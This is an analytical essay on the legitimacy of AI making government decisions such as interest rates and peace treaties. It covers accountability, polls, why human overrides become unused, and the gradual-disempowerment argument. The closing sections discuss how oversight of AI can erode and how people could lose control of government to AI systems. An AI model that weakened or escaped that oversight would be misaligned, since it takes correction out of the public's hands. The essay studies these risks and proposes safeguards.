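Legitimacy is the right of a decision-maker to be obeyed, and theories differ over where that right comes from. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) describes two views. Instrumentalists judge a decision-maker only by its results, while proceduralists judge it only by how it reaches decisions, for instance whether the people affected can understand the process and have a say. Danaher combines the two because each has odd consequences on its own. A pure instrumentalist would have to let a court mistreat witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate, and a pure proceduralist would have to accept a plainly disastrous decision as legitimate as long as everyone had had a say.

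On the instrumental view, a better decision-maker has a better claim to decide. The philosopher David Estlund set out this argument for rule by the knowledgeable, or epistocracy, in order to reject it:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them.
2. Some people know better than others how to reach those outcomes.
3. Giving those people authority makes good outcomes more likely, and so makes the decisions more legitimate.

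People can usually dispute the second step by doubting the experts. They could not do so with an AI whose superiority everyone accepted.

Refusing such an AI would also do harm. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so if the AI could keep unemployment 0.2 percentage points lower at the same rate of inflation, refusing it would leave about 340,000 more people unemployed. The war between Ethiopia and Eritrea killed an average of roughly 4,000 people a month before the ceasefire of June 2000, so a mediator who had ended it two months sooner might have saved thousands of lives. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should keep certain decisions, but it accepts that a government fails the public if it turns down a system that would clearly serve people better.

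Democracies already let unelected experts set interest rates, but the experts pursue a goal that politicians can change, and outside economists watch for mistakes. This precedent would apply to an AI only if both conditions still held.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

Engin and Hand's *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025) argues that people must keep some decisions even if an AI would make them better. In the 2026 paper, Engin and colleagues give four signs of such a decision: it settles fundamental rights, uses the state's power to coerce, has irreversible consequences, or needs a moral judgement that nobody could have written down in advance.

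In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. That objection might not apply to a good enough AI. Engin and colleagues' objection would apply however good the AI was, because they think authority over other people has to rest with someone the public can punish, remove or overrule. Auditors can record what an AI does and examine its reasoning, but the AI can't bear responsibility for the result.

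Their example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people who had received welfare payments. The government gradually removed human review of the notices, and hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful. Who was accountable became clear only through a Royal Commission, which reported in 2023. Robodebt was a crude program that made bad decisions, so it is weak evidence about an AI that makes good ones, but it does show how easily officials can lose track of who is responsible once a program does the work.

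Engin and colleagues reply to three objections:

- People write the AI's rules, so its decisions are arguably theirs. They answer that the decisions in question are the ones that rules written in advance don't cover.
- A second AI could supervise the first. This makes the chain of authority longer, but it still doesn't end with a person.
- An AI could be more consistent than human officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this and call it the strongest objection, but reply that better decisions still leave nobody to answer for them.

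The weakness in their position is that someone must answer for decisions that person may be unable to judge. They say themselves that the better an AI performs, the less anyone can meaningfully second-guess it. If a president signs a border treaty she can't evaluate, the public can dismiss her, but that would not improve the next treaty. She could instead answer for her choice to rely on the AI, as a minister answers for a department whose work he mostly hasn't checked. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) defends a similar arrangement, in which AI supports officials who remain answerable to elected politicians. This kind of accountability works better for interest rates, where voters can judge years of decisions, than for a single treaty.

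Being open to punishment can't be the only source of legitimacy. Colombians narrowly voted down their government's peace deal in 2016. Nobody could punish them for that decision, but they had a right to make it because they would have to live with the result. An AI can't share that right, but the people affected by a treaty it drafted could consent to it.

By Engin and colleagues' criteria, a government could probably delegate ordinary interest rate decisions. A quarter-point rise may put people out of work, but it doesn't take away a fundamental right, and the central bank can reverse it. Decisions in an emergency like March 2020 are harder to classify, because they may require judgements that the mandate doesn't cover. A treaty that moves a border meets at least three of the four criteria against delegation.

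### Reasoning that citizens cannot follow

Danaher uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms shape and limit what people can do. He focuses on understanding rather than privacy. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in decisions and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, so it threatens legitimacy even when the results are good.

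Danaher illustrates this with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. Workers know the purpose is to save space, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. He thinks citizens need more than this general knowledge. They must be able to examine and criticise the factors behind a decision that the state can force on them, though they don't have to follow every calculation.

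He doesn't recommend banning such systems, because they may produce better results and be less biased than officials. He looks for ways to keep people involved but finds problems with each. If the law requires human review, the reviewers may not understand the system, or only a few experts will, and power will pass to those experts. Giving each citizen a personal AI assistant might not help much. In the human-computer chess teams of the time, strong players could be a handicap because they overruled the computer too often. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little.

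Most citizens already can't follow the FOMC's reasoning. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts, but regards this as a compromise that we should improve on if we can. Outside economists can now check the Fed's arguments on citizens' behalf, but they might not be able to check a superintelligence's.

Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, is more hopeful because he thinks AI could make government easier to understand. Government is already hard to follow. When American regulators revised one air pollution limit, they took three years, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page explanation. An AI could translate such a record into plain language, point out the assumptions that matter and let a court question it easily. Caputo would also require a file on each government AI's purpose, tests and versions, and a new public process whenever an update amounted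 to changing a rule. His proposals seem workable for agencies that use AI to handle large records. For a superintelligence, they would depend on explanations that matched its actual reasoning, which no one can yet guarantee.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as people's belief that those with power over them hold it rightfully. By that definition, even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy. Social media companies gave billions of people a way to publish, but the public still questioned a few firms' right to set the rules for speech. When an AI can't explain each decision, Abiri suggests publishing its general principles, giving short, plain-language reasons for important decisions, and offering a reliable way to appeal. A central bank could do most of this, but a negotiator could not publish the least its government would accept.

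### Value choices in technical language

An AI that announces "the optimal rate is 4.25%" has already decided how much unemployment is acceptable in return for lower inflation. Suppose it forecasts that a higher rate would lead to 2.5% inflation and 5% unemployment, and a lower rate to 3% inflation and 4.5% unemployment. The difference in unemployment is about 850,000 Americans. If the inflation target is 2% and the lowest sustainable unemployment rate is 4%, a standard way to score the two is:

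L = (π − 2)² + w(u − 4)²

Here π is inflation, u is unemployment and w is the weight on unemployment. The loss is 0.25 + w at the higher interest rate and 1 + 0.25w at the lower one.

| Weight on unemployment (w) | Loss at the higher rate | Loss at the lower rate | "Optimal" choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.13 | Higher rate |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Either |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.50 | Lower rate |

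The forecasts are the same in every row, so the choice depends entirely on w. This is also a problem for Estlund's first step and for the assumption that the AI has a better record than the FOMC, because a record that looks better when w is 0.5 could look worse when w is 2.

Human committees make the same choice and usually say less about it. The FOMC doesn't publish a value for w, and its members may not agree on one. Congress could give an AI a value and require it to publish a table like this one at every meeting, which could make the choice more visible than it is today. But legislators might not want to vote on such a number, and it wouldn't show whether the people who lost their jobs were mostly young or mostly poor.

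In peace talks, nobody has the authority to choose the weight. Suppose a rebel commander will sign a ceasefire today in return for an amnesty. Insisting on trials would delay the ceasefire by six months, and 500 more people would die each month. But the AI also estimates that an amnesty would raise the chance of another war, which would kill 40,000 people, from 20% to 30%. Insisting on trials would then lead to 3,000 deaths during the delay but prevent an expected 4,000 later. If an amnesty raised the chance of war only to 25%, trials would prevent an expected 2,000 deaths, and the amnesty would save more lives.

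A superintelligence could estimate these figures much better than an envoy could. But in both calculations, justice matters only as a way to prevent deaths. Some victims' families would want trials even if more people died as a result, and others would want the shooting to stop. The AI could present several possible settlements and state what each assumes about the value of justice, but the two sides would still have to choose, because no legislature has authority over both.

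### What people tell pollsters

Trusting a chatbot to act in your best interests is very different from wanting it to govern, though some surveys seem to show that people would welcome AI in government. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58% of respondents said they trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, and 28% said this of elected officials. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* appears to misdescribe this result when it reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

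Support was lower when the project asked about decisions. In a round with 1,052 participants in 68 countries, nearly 38% said AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives, according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* attributes this view to "the global public", though a minority held it. Only about 34% trusted the companies that make the chatbots.

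The most striking American result comes from Rasmussen Reports (2025), which asked about giving an advanced AI "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Sharyl Attkisson's *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) gives the sample as 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39. The wording probably raised support, because the question mentioned that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and then asked people to assume that AI would keep improving. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens of all ages a more neutral question: how much they trusted AI to make ethical or unbiased decisions.

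| Poll | Subject of the question | Favourable to AI | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen Reports, October–November 2025 | AI control of most public policy | 41% | 49% |
| Sharyl Attkisson, reporting the same poll | AI control of the largest militaries, to reduce war casualties | 35% | 56% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Trust in AI to make ethical decisions | 23% | 64% |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Trust in AI to make unbiased decisions | 32% | 56% |

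Two surveys asked people to assume that AI was more accurate than people. In a later survey round by the Collective Intelligence Project, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than people. The participants came from an online panel and were mostly under 35. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 81% of Americans wanted both an AI and a person to read their medical scans even if the AI were proven more accurate, and 3% wanted only the AI.

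But people may dislike delegating decisions to anyone, not just to an AI. In the same Collective Intelligence Project survey, 3.7% wanted an AI to make community decisions for them, and only 8.4% wanted another person to do so. About half preferred to decide for themselves with an AI explaining the issues. Yet most people live under interest rates that a committee chose. None of these polls asked about interest rates or peace treaties, so they are only a rough guide to what people would accept.

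### How an override can disappear

A law that lets officials override an AI doesn't ensure they will know when to do it. Imagine an AI that makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. Human reviewers object to 70% of the mistakes, but also to 10% of the sound decisions. They raise 14 justified objections and 98 unjustified ones, so only one objection in eight is right. Overriding the AI whenever they object would be worthwhile only if the benefit of preventing a mistake were more than seven times the harm of blocking a sound decision.

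If the AI improves until it makes only two mistakes in 1,000 decisions, the same reviewers will be right only about once in every 70 times they override it. Their judgement hasn't got worse, but the override is now nearly useless except against disasters. Ambitious officials will also have a reason to avoid using it, because an official who wrongly overrides the AI has to explain why, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can say that everyone else would have done the same.

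The reviewers' judgement will probably get worse as well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay skilled enough to supervise a task by doing it, and that an AI takes that practice away. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when an automated system failed or misled them, even though they had the information to catch the problem. If the reviewers in the example came to recognise only 35% of the original 20 mistakes, their objections would be right one time in 15.

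Pilots have to practise flying without the autopilot. A central bank could similarly have its committee set rates without the AI at two of its eight meetings a year. The decisions at those meetings would be slightly worse, but the bank would keep people who could do the job. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI companies slip deliberately flawed proposals in among the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. Governments could use the same test. A low count would show that the reviewers were rubber-stamping proposals, though a high count would be less conclusive because people can plant only the kinds of flaw they understand.

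Competition can also make an override too risky to use. If one government's AI answers every offer within a minute, a rival whose army is under attack may lose ground while it waits two weeks for a committee's review. Central banks face much less of this pressure, since the Fed loses little if the European Central Bank decides faster.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their governments this way without any AI seizing power. Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of a country's work and policing, the government might need its citizens even less, and elections would be the main remaining check on its power.

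Elections might not be enough to keep voters in control of government. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who still pass the laws but ask AI systems which ones to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means. Crime and corruption might fall and public services might improve. Good decisions would help hide the loss of control, because voters would see little reason to complain. A parliament could still vote to take authority back, but it might need the same AI systems to plan the change and carry it out.

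They expect people who resist this to lose out to people who don't, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the story too one-sided, arguing that it includes only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaves out people who organise, protest and change the law. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

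Events in Albania give Jedlička some support, since opposition politicians there took the government to court over an AI minister that had no real power. The surveys also suggest that many people would object to being governed by AI. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and they answer that pressure in one area spreads to others. For example, companies that profit from AI can pay to influence the politicians who might restrict it. Jedlička doesn't show that the opposition would be strong enough or arrive in time, and he expects serious social conflict rather than a smooth correction. His criticism makes a quiet, steady loss of control less certain, but not unlikely.

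### Taking back a rate and taking back a border

The value of an override depends on how much people can still undo when they use it. A rate decision is easy to reverse only while somebody can recognise the mistake. If an AI set the policy rate half a percentage point too high and the committee corrected it six weeks later, a business with a $1 million loan tied to the policy rate would pay about $580 extra. If nobody noticed for two years, it would pay $10,000 extra, and some firms would have closed in the meantime.

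Authority over interest rates can be much harder to take back than a single rate decision. Engin and colleagues argue that a government can deprive later generations of a real choice by building a system they can't practically replace. A legislature could reduce this risk by making the AI's authority expire every two years unless it voted to renew it. But the vote would be a formality if the central bank no longer employed anyone who could set rates.

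Ceded territory is far harder to recover, because the other side controls it after the handover. By the time a government regrets the new border, families may have moved and the neighbour may have built fortifications, so the power to override the AI's decision is useful mainly before the army withdraws.

Negotiators can make part of a treaty reversible. Under the 1979 peace treaty with Egypt, Israel withdrew from Sinai in stages over three years, finishing in April 1982, which gave it time to see whether Egypt was keeping its promises. An AI could design such stages well, and a government could require a human decision before each one. But each withdrawal would leave the government with less land to hold back if it changed its mind.
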